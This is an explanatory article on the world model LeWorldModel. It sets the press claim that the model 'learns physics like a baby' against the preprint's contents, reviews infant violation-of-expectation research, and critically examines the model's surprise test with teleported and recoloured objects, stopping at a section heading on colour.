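# Intuitive physics in LeWorldModel and the claim that it learns physics like a baby

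## The model and what newspapers said about it

LeWorldModel is a small artificial intelligence model that learns, from video of simulated scenes, to predict how a scene will change after an action. Such models are called world models. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *LeWorldModel*, a preprint (a paper posted online before journal publication) released on 13 March 2026. Yann LeCun, one of the five authors, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and is a leading advocate of AI that learns how the physical world behaves instead of learning mainly from text.

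Eleven weeks later, on 29 May 2026, Correio, a newspaper in Salvador, Brazil, ran an article about the model by Mariana Rios, headlined "Nova IA aprende física como um bebê e impressiona pesquisadores" ("New AI learns physics like a baby and impresses researchers"). Rios (2026) describes a project to give machines a kind of "intuitive physics". The term covers the everyday expectations about objects that people have without being taught, such as that things persist, move continuously and do not pass through each other.

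The headline makes one claim about what the model has learned and another about how it learned, and either could be true without the other. A model could acquire a baby's expectations in a way very unlike a baby's, or it could learn by watching, as babies partly do, and end up with few of those expectations. Judging the headline requires knowing what LeWorldModel takes in, what it produces and what its authors measured.

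### How the model works

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a design that LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the next observation instead of its pixels. Randall Balestriero, a computer scientist at Brown University and LeCun's co-author on the preprint, explained to Quanta Magazine (2025) that with images and video, "there are too many details you don't want to model". In the magazine's example of a suburban street, a model that works pixel by pixel may focus on the motion of leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light.

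The model has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns one video frame into a latent vector, a list of 192 numbers. A frame measures 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values for each, about 150,000 numbers in total, so the encoder outputs roughly one number for every 780 it receives. Training determines what the vector records about the scene, and nobody assigns meanings to individual numbers, such as the position or angle of a block.

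The predictor forecasts the next latent vector from earlier ones and from the actions. Successive frames are five simulator steps apart, and the predictor receives the five actions between them as a single input. If the video shows a dot moving towards a block, for example, the predictor uses the vectors for the latest three frames and the dot's movements to forecast the vector for the frame five steps later. In the simplest simulated environment, it uses only one frame.

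During training the encoder also processes the frame that actually came next. Call its vector *z* and the forecast *ẑ*. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together so as to shrink this quantity:

loss = ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + *λ* · SIGReg(*Z*)

The first term is the forecast error, the squared distance between two lists of 192 numbers. With this term alone, the encoder could make every forecast correct by giving every frame the same vector, which would be useless. The second term, whose weight *λ* is set to 0.1, prevents this by pushing the vectors *Z* of many frames towards a bell-curve distribution. The model learns from these two terms alone, using frames and actions without any text, rewards or labels that name objects or give their positions.

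Maes and colleagues built the model for planning. It receives an image of the current scene and an image of the desired one, and the encoder turns both into vectors. A search procedure then draws 300 random sequences of actions. For each sequence, the predictor makes a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is used to predict the next. The procedure keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted final states are closest to the goal's vector, draws 300 new sequences similar to them, and repeats this up to 30 times in one environment and 10 times in the others. The final plan covers five predictions, or 25 simulator steps. The simulated agent carries it out, and the search begins again from the new frame.

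LeWorldModel therefore outputs only forecast vectors, not sentences or verdicts on whether an event is possible. Any evidence that it grasps objects is indirect, such as successful plans or the size of the forecast error when something odd happens. Maes and colleagues call this error the model's surprise. They also trained small additional models, called probes, to read physical quantities such as position from the finished vectors, and a decoder that turns vectors back into pictures for people to inspect.

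LeWorldModel's small size affected how the press received it. The encoder has about 5 million adjustable parameters and the predictor about 10 million, and the whole model trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Agenda Digitale, an Italian online magazine, compares the total of 15 million with the 70 billion or more that it gives for an average language model.

### Four simulated environments and two comparison models

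Maes and colleagues trained the model separately in each of four simulated environments, on 10,000 or 20,000 recorded episodes apiece.

- TwoRoom is a flat map of two rooms with a wall between them and a single door. A red dot has to travel from a random place in one room to a random place in the other.
- Push-T, a common benchmark in robotics, is flat as well. A blue dot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position and angle, and pushing is the only way it can act on the block.
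- OGBench-Cube is three-dimensional. A robotic arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a target location.
- Reacher has an arm with two joints that moves in a plane and has to reach a given configuration.

The probe and surprise tests of physical understanding cover TwoRoom, Push-T and OGBench-Cube, but not Reacher, which tests planning. So whatever physics these tests detect, the model learned it from scenes with very few moving bodies: a lone dot, a dot and a block, or an arm and a cube.

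Most of the preprint's figures compare LeWorldModel with two other world models, and the meaning of a good score depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image model from Meta already trained on about 124 million images, as its encoder. The encoder stays frozen, and only the predictor learns from the simulator. Because a frozen encoder cannot start giving every frame the same vector, DINO-WM needs no second term in its loss. It also represents each frame with about 200 times as many units as LeWorldModel does. The original DINO-WM also receives readings of the agent's body position, but Maes and colleagues withheld these in most comparisons so that both models would work from images alone. When LeWorldModel matches DINO-WM, a model trained only on narrow video from one simulator has done as well as one whose encoder was already trained on a broad range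 of images.

PLDM is more similar to LeWorldModel. It also learns its encoder from scratch on the same simulator video and predicts the next vector. The two differ in how they keep the vectors apart. PLDM's loss has seven terms, with six weights to tune. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations of weights on Push-T and used the best one in all four environments, although PLDM's developers had tuned the weights separately for each environment. They applied the same rule to LeWorldModel, but it puts a model with six weights to tune at a greater disadvantage than a model with one. PLDM's scores outside Push-T may therefore understate what it can do.

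The ranking on the planning tasks varied by environment. LeWorldModel came first on Push-T and Reacher. DINO-WM was slightly ahead on OGBench-Cube, the most visually complex of the four, and both rivals did better in TwoRoom, the simplest. The project page, also titled *LeWorldModel*, lists the time for one plan as about one second, compared with 47 seconds for DINO-WM.

### What Correio reported

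Rios credits the information to the Tages-Anzeiger, a German-language daily in Zurich. The Swiss article's content is available only through Correio, so the reported results are secondhand and translated, and readers cannot tell which phrases Correio added.

Correio's article mixes what the project is for with what the model has done, and the two need separating before anyone can test them. The broadest claim stands in the headline:

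1. LeWorldModel learns physics as a baby does. The word "bebê" occurs only there. In the text, Rios goes no further than calling intuitive physics fundamental to how people understand the world from childhood on.

Four further items are aims. Rios writes that the system "tenta", or tries, to have the AI learn basic physical relations, and gives these examples:

2. Movement.
3. Gravity.
4. Object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is hidden.
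5. Causality, as when a push makes a block move.

The article then turns to results. According to Rios's summary of the Tages-Anzeiger, the system has demonstrated the ability to do the following:

6. Anticipate trajectories.
7. Recognise spatial relations.
8. Interpret simple physical situations even when part of the information is not visible.

The aims only partly match the results. Anticipating trajectories clearly corresponds to the results on movement. No result covers gravity or causality, though a hurried reader could easily think the model had mastered them. Object permanence may correspond to the eighth item, but the wording there is loose. If "part of the information" means an object behind a screen, the reported result is close to object permanence. The phrase could equally mean a quantity that a single frame does not show, such as the speed of a moving dot, which would be a far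 more modest result.

The article's description of the training also works better as a contrast with chatbots than as an account of this model. Rios writes that the system learns without depending exclusively on large quantities of text, and that it watches simulated environments instead of only reading. Both phrases allow for some training on text, but LeWorldModel was trained without any.

The article does not name any of the impressed researchers mentioned in its headline. The only scientist whose views it gives is LeCun, a co-author, whom it presents as the project's leader and Meta's chief AI scientist. The preprint lists Lucas Maes and Quentin Le Lidec as equal first contributors and LeCun fourth, with New York University as his affiliation. LeCun had left Meta by then. He told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of the decision in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old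 has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions*, gives his current posts as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he founded, and professor at New York University.

Other outlets got the same facts wrong. Index.vn, a Vietnamese news site, wrongly reports that LeCun is not a direct author of the work. An explainer page headed *LeWorldModel*, on a site of the French Tech Journal, lists Meta's research laboratory FAIR among the affiliations, which the preprint does not, and dates the research to March 2025, a year early. None of these errors concerns the physics, but they suggest that much of the coverage was based on other coverage or on LeCun's reputation, with little checking against the preprint, whose first page gives the correct information on all these points.

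### Where the baby came from

The preprint does not compare its model with a baby. The closest it comes is explaining that the surprise test was inspired by a method from developmental psychology. The word "intuitive" does come from the preprint, whose introduction describes probing the model's "intuitive physical understanding". The stated objective is to learn representations that capture how an environment changes and that can later be used for a range of tasks. Correio's list of aims, which includes gravity and object permanence, is not in the preprint.

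Reports about AMI Labs, which announced $1.03 billion in funding three days before the preprint appeared, already contained a very similar list. InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models*, a French trade report on the funding, says LeCun believes that a child of eighteen months understands gravity, object permanence and cause and effect well before mastering language. These are three of Correio's four aims. On 15 March, Sofokleous10's *Μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να φτάσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), on a Greek financial site, said that world models learn like babies, by observing the physical world. LeCun also made his general case for world models in an April lecture, recorded in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Without the Swiss article this is a guess, but that general case most likely supplied the baby comparison and the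 list of aims, which were then applied to one particular model.

The comparison to a baby is older than AMI Labs. In 2022 Springer Nature announced a paper on PLATO, a system from the AI company DeepMind, in a press release reproduced in Scimex's *Making a computer think like a baby*. The release described PLATO as learning the common-sense rules of the physical world "in a similar way to a baby" and reported that it showed surprise at impossible scenes. Before LeWorldModel, Garrido (2025), which LeCun co-authored, tested a video model called V-JEPA on three collections of videos made for studying intuitive physics. V-JEPA and LeWorldModel share a family name, and LeCun co-authored the papers on both, but they are separate models with separate training, so a result for V-JEPA is not evidence about LeWorldModel.

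### How other accounts described its understanding

Agenda Digitale stays closest to the preprint. Its article gives the names and most of the affiliations correctly, explains both terms of the loss and describes the surprise test, in which the forecast error jumped when an object suddenly appeared somewhere else but changed much less when an object changed colour. From this result, the article cautiously concludes that the latent vectors have encoded "qualcosa di simile a una nozione intuitiva di plausibilità fisica" (something similar to an intuitive notion of physical plausibility).

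The same article is less accurate about performance. It calls OGBench-Cube a 3D navigation task, though the task is to pick up a cube and place it. It also says that 15 million well-designed parameters beat models a hundred times larger at robotic planning. That claim leaves out the environments where LeWorldModel did worse than DINO-WM.

French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*, written in the week of the preprint's release, draws a broader conclusion from the same test. It puts "intuitive physics" in quotation marks and calls it emergent, meaning that nobody built it in. It says the jumps in forecast error suggest that the model "has internalized basic physical rules" without explicit teaching. The plural "rules" goes further than Agenda Digitale's notion of plausibility, since the test included only one kind of impossible event, a sudden change of place. The article is more careful about planning,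 saying that models with pretrained encoders still do better in visually complex 3D scenes.

The strongest language comes from Financial Express, an Indian business daily. It says that a recent paper by LeCun shows how to give AI models common sense, which it describes as understanding the world "like a human being", and it credits LeWorldModel with "advanced physical reasoning and planning capabilities". The preprint doesn't use the term "common sense", and the newspaper mentions no experiment with LeWorldModel that readers could trace the claim to. Its one concrete example is about other systems, early prototypes at AMI Labs, which it says immediately flag a video as impossible when a thrown ball turns into a cube or vanishes. None of LeWorldModel's four environments contains a ball, and in the preprint's test objects changed place or colour but never changed shape or disappeared. The article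 names LeWorldModel a few paragraphs later as one of LeCun's breakthroughs, so readers may well think the vanishing-ball example describes it.

These accounts add two claims to Correio's eight:

9. LeWorldModel has something like an intuitive sense of what is physically plausible, which shows in its surprise at impossible events. Agenda Digitale and French Tech Journal both say this, in different strengths.
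10. LeWorldModel reasons about the physical world at an advanced level, with a common sense like that of people. This is the version in Financial Express.

Rios's article in Correio omits the ninth claim, about the surprise test. The omission is odd because the article's headline mentions a baby, and the surprise test is the only procedure in the preprint taken from the study of babies.

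## Intuitive physics in infants and how psychologists test it

The surprise test is based on violation of expectation, a method psychologists developed in the 1980s. Babies cannot answer questions, so researchers show them a possible and an impossible event and time how long they look at each. Most of the evidence about when babies grasp basic physics came from this method. Psychologists still disagree about what it means when babies look longer at the impossible event, and many of their doubts apply equally to a model's forecast errors.

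### What intuitive physics is and is not

People hold the expectations that make up intuitive physics without using equations, and some of these expectations are wrong. For example, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (2024), a review by Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon in *Psychological Review*, reports that infants of seven and a half months look longer when a box stays up with only the middle third of its base on a narrow support. The box should balance according to textbook physics, but the infants seem to follow a cruder rule that a box stays up only when at least half of its base rests on something.

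The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to reach a toy they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that for them the hidden toy no longer exists. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, pointed out that the search takes two coordinated actions, one on the cloth and one on the toy, which babies of that age generally cannot combine. A baby could therefore know where the toy is and still fail to get it. Nine-month-olds do search, but they often return to the first hiding place after watching the toy go into a second, according to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*. Tests based on looking do not require babies to reach for anything.

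Intuitive physics is also different from recognising objects. Young infants can keep track of a hidden object without keeping track of what it looks like. Margoni and colleagues report that infants as young as two and a half months show surprise when an object disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another, but that they show none when an object changes colour out of sight until they are about eleven and a half months old. This age difference matters for LeWorldModel's test, in which objects changed colour as well as place.

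In adults, intuitive physics seems to be a distinct ability. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* found that people who did well on one kind of physical judgement tended to do well on others, and that neither spatial ability nor working memory explained the correlation.

### The main expectations and their ages

*Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* lists four expectations about objects, a list that goes back to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke: continuity, solidity, gravity and inertia. Object permanence follows from continuity, since an object on an unbroken path must exist at every point along it, including the hidden ones. The table gives the youngest age at which researchers have reported each expectation from infants' looking times, according to Margoni and colleagues.

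| Expectation | Event that held infants' gaze longer | Youngest age reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence: a hidden object still exists | A screen swings through the place where a hidden box stands | 3.5 months |
| Continuity: objects move along unbroken paths | An object goes behind one screen and emerges from another without crossing the gap | 2.5 months |
| Solidity: objects do not pass through one another | An object rolls through an obstacle behind a screen | 2.5 months |
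| Support and gravity: unsupported objects fall | A box stays in midair after a hand lets go of it | 4.5 months |
| Inertia: objects do not change their motion abruptly | No standard event | Not settled |

The continuity and solidity tests also hide the object, so success at two and a half months implies some form of object permanence at that age. In the solidity test that Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe, a screen lifts to show a ball resting either in front of a wall or beyond it, and infants look longer when the ball is beyond the wall. The evidence on inertia is more limited. Baillargeon and colleagues cited early work suggesting that young infants expect objects to keep moving in a straight line, but no age for this expectation is as widely accepted as the ages for the others.

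Correio's list of aims also included causality, and Margoni and colleagues' review describes an experiment on it. Eleven-month-old infants watched a medium-sized cylinder roll into a toy bug and push it halfway along a track. They then looked longer when a small cylinder pushed the bug all the way to the end than when a large one did. By that age, infants apparently expect a bigger cause to have a bigger effect.

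All these ages are group averages, and they depend on the display. In one solidity experiment, girls of four and a half months noticed that an object had rolled through an obstacle, but boys did not. Boys' depth vision matures later, so they probably could not tell whether the obstacle stood in the way. With a clearer layout, both sexes noticed at two and a half months.

Infants who notice a physical violation in one kind of event often miss it in another. By three and a half months, they look longer when a tall object disappears behind a short screen. They don't notice the same mismatch until about seven and a half months if the object goes into a short container, twelve months if it goes under a short cover, and fourteen months if it goes into a short tube. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence of a general understanding of objects.

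### The rotating-screen experiment

Baillargeon and colleagues introduced the best-known test in their 1985 paper, which studied 21 infants of about five and a half months. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (1987), Baillargeon tried it on 24 younger infants, aged about four and a half months, with 12 in an experimental group and 12 in a control group.

1. The infant handled a yellow box for a few seconds, then sat on a parent's lap and saw the box standing behind a screen that lay flat on the floor of a small stage.
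2. With the box gone, the screen swung up and over like a drawbridge, through a half circle of 180 degrees, and back again. The experimenter repeated this until the infant's looking time had fallen by half, or for nine trials at most. Psychologists call this phase habituation.
3. With the box back in place, the infant saw a possible event. The screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 112 degrees, where it would have touched the box, and swung back.
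4. The infant also saw an impossible event. The screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A second experimenter had secretly lowered the box on a platform and raised it again.

The two events alternated up to four times each. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or after a minute of looking. Two observers who could not see the stage recorded the infant's gaze through peepholes.

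Infants looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds on average and at the possible one for 17.7. A control group that saw the same two screen movements without a box looked for 15.1 and 16.2 seconds. Baillargeon concluded that infants knew the box was still behind the screen and expected it to stop the screen. The test therefore depends on understanding both permanence and solidity, and a baby who failed it might lack either. Margoni and colleagues treat the method as giving a yes-or-no answer, so a difference in looking time that was twice as large would not show that an event was twice as surprising.

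The result was less clear at three and a half months. Baillargeon tested 40 infants of about that age, half of them controls, and found no overall difference. She then divided them by how quickly they had lost interest during habituation. In the experimental group, the nine fast infants looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds) than at the possible one (14.7 seconds), but the eleven slow infants did not. Another group of 24 infants showed the same difference between fast and slow infants. The often-quoted age of three and a half months for this test is therefore based on about half of the infants who saw the impossible event.

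An impossible event always looks different from a possible one in some way, here in the length of the swing. Researchers must design the test so that this visible difference cannot explain how long infants look. In Baillargeon's impossible event, the screen repeated the swing that infants were already bored with, so infants attracted only by new movements should have looked longer at the possible event. She used a control group to check whether the long swing was simply more interesting to watch.

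She also matched smaller details. The platform moved in every event, so infants could not use its noise to tell the events apart, and a pause in the possible event kept the box hidden for a similar share of the time. Half of the infants saw the impossible event first. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, which presents the model PLATO, matches its artificial scenes even more closely. For example, a plank ends up flat on the floor, which is possible if the scene was empty but impossible if the plank fell on an object.

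### Surprise or a preference for the familiar

The impossible event repeats the old swing, which guards against a preference for novelty, but after a short exposure infants often keep looking at the familiar thing, perhaps because they have not finished taking it in. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds with it and a new one after 30. Babies still taking in the 180-degree swing would look longer at the impossible event even if they did not know it was impossible.

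Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this argument into a formula:

looking time = *L* ± *CS* ± *CB* ± *P*

*L* is the infant's general level of looking. *CS* is the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, *CB* the effect of a change in whether a box is present, and *P* the effect of impossibility. Each effect takes a plus sign when the change or the impossibility occurs and a minus sign when it does not. After habituation to the full swing without a box, the two test events come out as follows:

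impossible event = *L* − *CS* + *CB* + *P*

possible event = *L* + *CS* + *CB* − *P*

difference = 2*P* − 2*CS*

Infants will look longer at the impossible event if *P* is positive, meaning they are surprised, or if *P* is zero and *CS* is negative, meaning they prefer the familiar swing. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from these two events alone.

Bogartz and colleagues therefore varied what infants saw first. They habituated three groups of 12 infants, aged about five and a half months, to the full swing without a box, the short swing with a box, or the impossible event itself. Every infant then saw four test events. The two change effects fitted the looking times well, and adding *P* barely improved the fit. Infants habituated as in the original experiment looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7, though this reversed difference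 was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those given fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as expected from the argument.

Their evidence from five infants who preferred the familiar swing is weaker. They reported that these infants reproduced Baillargeon's result, but they had selected them for looking longer at the 180-degree test events. One of those events was the impossible event, so the selection partly produced the match.

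Margoni and colleagues reply first with the control conditions. These have no box, so the 180-degree movement is possible, but a preference for the familiar swing should still make infants look longer at it. Baillargeon's control infants showed no such preference. Some tests, including the one with the box in midair, also have no habituation phase, so infants have no earlier event to prefer. And at three and a half months, it was the fast habituators who looked longer at the impossible event, even though they should already have lost interest in the swing.

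The results of experiments with hints are even harder to explain by familiarity. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window and failed to appear in the window. Infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, did not look longer at the same event. The hint had given them an explanation, that one rabbit went behind the screen and another came out.

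Baillargeon helped invent the method, and she and her co-authors acknowledge that their review is not neutral. But they also advise that more than two different test events can confuse infants. Bogartz and colleagues showed each infant four, which may be one reason they found no effect of impossibility.

### What newer studies have found

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. It compared the effect of unexpected events on looking time with the effect of visual novelty. Unexpected events added about 2.1 seconds of looking, or 25 per cent, and visual novelty added about 1.7 seconds. Both effects are small (0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations), so a single infant's looking time is weak evidence that the infant found an event unexpected.

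Kunin and colleagues found that infants who habituated faster responded more to visual novelty but no more to unexpected events, and that the response to unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants. This is good evidence that the two responses differ, because the same factors should strengthen both if surprise were only a response to novelty. The habituation result also weakens the argument from fast habituators, since the pattern Baillargeon found at three and a half months does not hold across the pooled studies.

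But the analysis pooled old studies rather than repeating them. One check suggested that studies with weak results were missing, and another did not. Correcting for the possibly missing studies lowered the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, still above zero. Several papers in which infants looked longer at expected or familiar events were excluded because they lacked the necessary figures. Most of the 76 studies tested expectations about people and other agents, though the effect did not differ detectably between agents and objects. The 76 studies did not include the rotating-screen experiments of the 1980s.

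Studies that measure infants' pupils, which researchers believe widen with surprise, have given less support. In *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, the 18-month-olds' pupils responded when events broke expectations about hidden objects, but the 10-month-olds' did not. The older group's result shows that the procedure can detect such expectations, at least when they are strong. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) tested 21 infants aged nine to ten months with four kinds of violation, including solidity, and found no clear response. With so few infants, they could have missed a modest effect.

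Paulus (2022) argues that researchers should stop using the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. The pooled results favour keeping it, since novelty does not fully account for the longer looks. Findings for the youngest infants are less secure, especially for object permanence, where the evidence before ten months comes mainly from looking times.

### Innate or learned

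Spelke holds that infants are born with a conception of objects as bounded things that exist and move continuously. The main argument for this view, known as core knowledge, is that infants show these expectations so early. If infants of three and a half months expect a hidden box to stop a screen, that expectation cannot depend on the coordinated actions that Piaget thought necessary, because those actions begin months later.

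Infants could still have learned an expectation that they show early. Baillargeon suggested in 1987 that they might be born with a mechanism for learning it from only a limited set of observations. For instance, babies under four months stretch their arms towards objects, and could notice that their hands sometimes hide the objects and sometimes disappear behind them. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* also treats the ability to keep a hidden object in mind as acquired, at around five months.

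Margoni and colleagues describe an account that combines the two. In it, a few basic principles guide infants' reasoning from birth, and infants then learn which features matter in each kind of event by watching and handling things. This fits their slow progress from screens to containers, covers and tubes. It also fits the finding that infants of ten and a half months notice a green ball turning red behind a screen if they have first handled a green ball and a red ball, about a month earlier than they otherwise would.

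A positive result in a looking-time test shows that a baby has an expectation, but not how the baby acquired it. The method works only from about two months of age, and by then a baby has watched many objects and could have learned from them.

### What a test must control

Before longer looking in a baby, or a larger forecast error in a model, counts as evidence of a physical expectation, researchers need to rule out simpler explanations. The infant experiments suggest these controls:

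- The impossible event should be no newer to the eye than the possible one, and should change no more of the scene.
- Researchers should vary or equalise what the subject has seen beforehand, so that a preference for the familiar cannot produce the result.
- The same movement or change should also appear in a scene where it breaks no physical rule. The extra surprise should then disappear.
- Order, timing and sound should not distinguish the two events.
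- The subject must be able to perceive the feature that makes the event impossible. Otherwise, a lack of surprise reveals nothing about its physics.
- The result should hold across different objects and scenes, so that a narrow expectation about one display does not pass for a general one about objects.

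## Surprise at teleported and recoloured objects

In the surprise test that Agenda Digitale and French Tech Journal relied on, Maes and colleagues created an impossible event by teleporting an object to a random position partway through an episode. For comparison, they ran episodes in which an object suddenly changed colour, which looks odd but doesn't move anything.

### How the test works

Maes and colleagues define surprise only in words, as the discrepancy between the predicted and the observed future. The obvious formula is the first term of the training loss, taken one step at a time:

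surprise at step *t* = ‖*ẑ*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖²

Here *ẑ*ₜ is the forecast vector and *z*ₜ is the observed one. Surprise is high whenever the two are far apart, whether or not the cause involves physics. A change that the encoder leaves out of its vectors cannot raise surprise.

In each of three environments, Maes and colleagues generated an unaltered trajectory, one with a colour change and one with a teleportation. A policy, a program that chooses actions, moved the agent in every trajectory.

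| Environment | Policy controlling the agent | What changes colour | What jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Expert, heading for a goal | The dot | The dot |
| Push-T | Random, but biased towards touching the block | The block | The dot and the block |
| OGBench-Cube | Expert, picking up the cube and placing it | The cube | The cube |

### Results for the three models

LeWorldModel's surprise stayed low during unaltered trajectories and spiked when objects were teleported. The rise was statistically significant in all three environments (paired t-test, *p* < 0.01). Colour changes produced a weaker rise that was not significant. Maes and colleagues also ran the test on PLDM and DINO-WM, with different results.

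| Model | TwoRoom and Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Significant rise for jumps, not for colour changes | Significant rise for the jump, not for the colour change |
| PLDM | Significant rise for both | Weaker rise, not consistently significant |
| DINO-WM | Clear rise for both | No significant rise for either |

Neither the preprint nor the project page gives the number of trajectories in these comparisons, the average size of each rise, or the range of frames over which Maes and colleagues measured it. The instructions published with the code cover only training and planning.

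The number of trajectories matters because of how a paired t-test works. It takes the rise in surprise for each pair of trajectories, one altered and one untouched, and computes

*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*)

where *m* is the average rise, *s* is the standard deviation of the rises and *n* is the number of pairs. With five pairs, the average rise must exceed about 2.1 standard deviations to reach *p* < 0.01. With 100 pairs, 0.26 standard deviations is enough. A moderate response to colour could therefore miss significance in a small sample and pass easily in a large one.

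Maes and colleagues conclude from the two results that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. But the rise in surprise being significant after jumps and non-significant after colour changes does not establish that the two rises differ. That would require a direct comparison between them, which the preprint does not report.

### Two repeats of the test

*LLMs Predict Words. World Models Predict Physics* (2026), a web report on an informal repeat using the published model, agreed with the preprint. Averaged over five episodes, surprise was 3.87 times its normal level for teleportation and 0.88 times for a change of tint. Five episodes are very few, and the report does not give the strength of the tint.

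*Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a larger scale and found that LeWorldModel responded strongly to colour changes. It used 100 events per environment, with starting frames and actions matched across conditions. The table gives the average forecast error at the moment of the change.

| Environment | Ordinary steps | Colour change | Jump | Jump divided by colour change |
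|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.069 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 1.3 |
| Push-T | 0.010 | 0.77 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.004 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.9 |

Jumps still caused more surprise than colour changes in every environment, as in the preprint. But colour changes raised the error to between 23 and 139 times its usual level, and in TwoRoom the model responded almost equally to jumps and colour changes.

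In the Push-T row, Wu and colleagues recoloured the goal region instead of the block, so that test is not an exact repeat. The other results may differ because Maes and colleagues used few trajectories or milder colours, or averaged over many frames, which would dilute a brief spike. The preprint gives too little detail to tell. On present evidence, LeWorldModel responds more to jumps than to colour changes, but it clearly responds to both.

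### An example on a line

A spike in surprise requires little knowledge of physics. Suppose an object moving along a line appears at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in successive frames, then jumps to 0.9. A simple predictor that extrapolates at constant velocity forecasts 0.4, so its squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. An even simpler one that always predicts no movement forecasts 0.3, so its squared error is 0.6², or 0.36.

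The table adds two events involving a solid wall at 0.5. In both, the object has kept moving at its usual pace and just reached the wall.

| Event | Next position | Error, constant velocity | Error, nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step from 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Jump from 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Object glides on through the wall | 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Object stops at the wall | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

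Both predictors' errors spike when the object teleports. One predictor wrongly assumes that nothing moves, yet its error reaches 36 times its ordinary level. A spike at a teleportation therefore does not show that a model has learned how things move.

Neither predictor's error spikes when the object passes through the wall, even though this violates solidity. The constant-velocity predictor has a larger error when the object stops, which is physically possible, because its error depends on whether the object keeps moving as before.

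A video model's forecast error can be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a larger video model from the same family as LeWorldModel, on scenes in which a ball either stopped in mid-fall or kept falling. Its error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a matched pair of videos in which three video models had larger errors around the possible event, perhaps because only that video contained the relevant motion. Neither result is about LeWorldModel.

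### From a spike to an understanding of physics

*LLMs Predict Words. World Models Predict Physics* takes the contrast between jumps and colour changes as proof that LeWorldModel learned "Physics, Not Pixels". That conclusion follows only if the model's surprise at a jump occurs because the jump is impossible rather than because it is large, the colour change is a fair comparison, and the model's expectations cover more of physics than sudden changes of place.

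#### The size of the change

A jump to a random position is usually large as well as impossible. TwoRoom's training episodes last 92 steps on average, so the dot normally covers about a twentieth of its route in the five steps between frames. A random jump can move it across the map.

Infant researchers control for such differences. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018), which introduced the method as a test for AI systems, also stresses that the possible display must be "carefully matched" to the impossible one. In LeWorldModel's test, no possible event changes an object's position as much as the teleportation does.

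A rough calculation suggests that the size of the change could explain the height of the spike. Training pushes the latent vectors towards a distribution in which each of the 192 numbers has a variance of 1. For two unrelated vectors from that distribution, the average squared difference between corresponding numbers is 2. Wu and colleagues measured 2.06 for jumps in TwoRoom and 1.94 in Push-T. If they averaged over the 192 numbers, as the published training procedure does, the forecast was about as far from the new frame as from a frame picked at random. A perfect predictor and one that assumed nothing moves would both score about the same, because neither could predict a random jump, so the height of the spike can't distinguish between them.

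An experiment without teleportation gives better evidence that LeWorldModel has learned something about motion. Hristov and colleagues simulated five actions and kept the resulting final frame fixed. They gave the predictor the correct actions, zero actions (no movement), or the actions in reverse, in 256 episodes each for TwoRoom and Push-T. Compared with the correct actions, reversed actions raised the error by 1.88 in TwoRoom and 0.38 in Push-T, and zero actions raised it by 1.46 and 0.17.

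The frames were the same in every condition, so the size of the visible change cannot explain these differences. A predictor that always forecast no movement would have had the same error in all of them. LeWorldModel's forecasts therefore depend on what the actions should do.

The same experiment weakens the link between surprise and physical impossibility. A dot that moves left instead of right breaks no physical rule and only fails to match the reversed action. Yet in TwoRoom this mismatch raised the error almost as much as teleportation did in Wu and colleagues' test. A high score means that the forecast and the outcome disagree, which can happen even when the outcome is physically possible.

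#### Colour as a comparison

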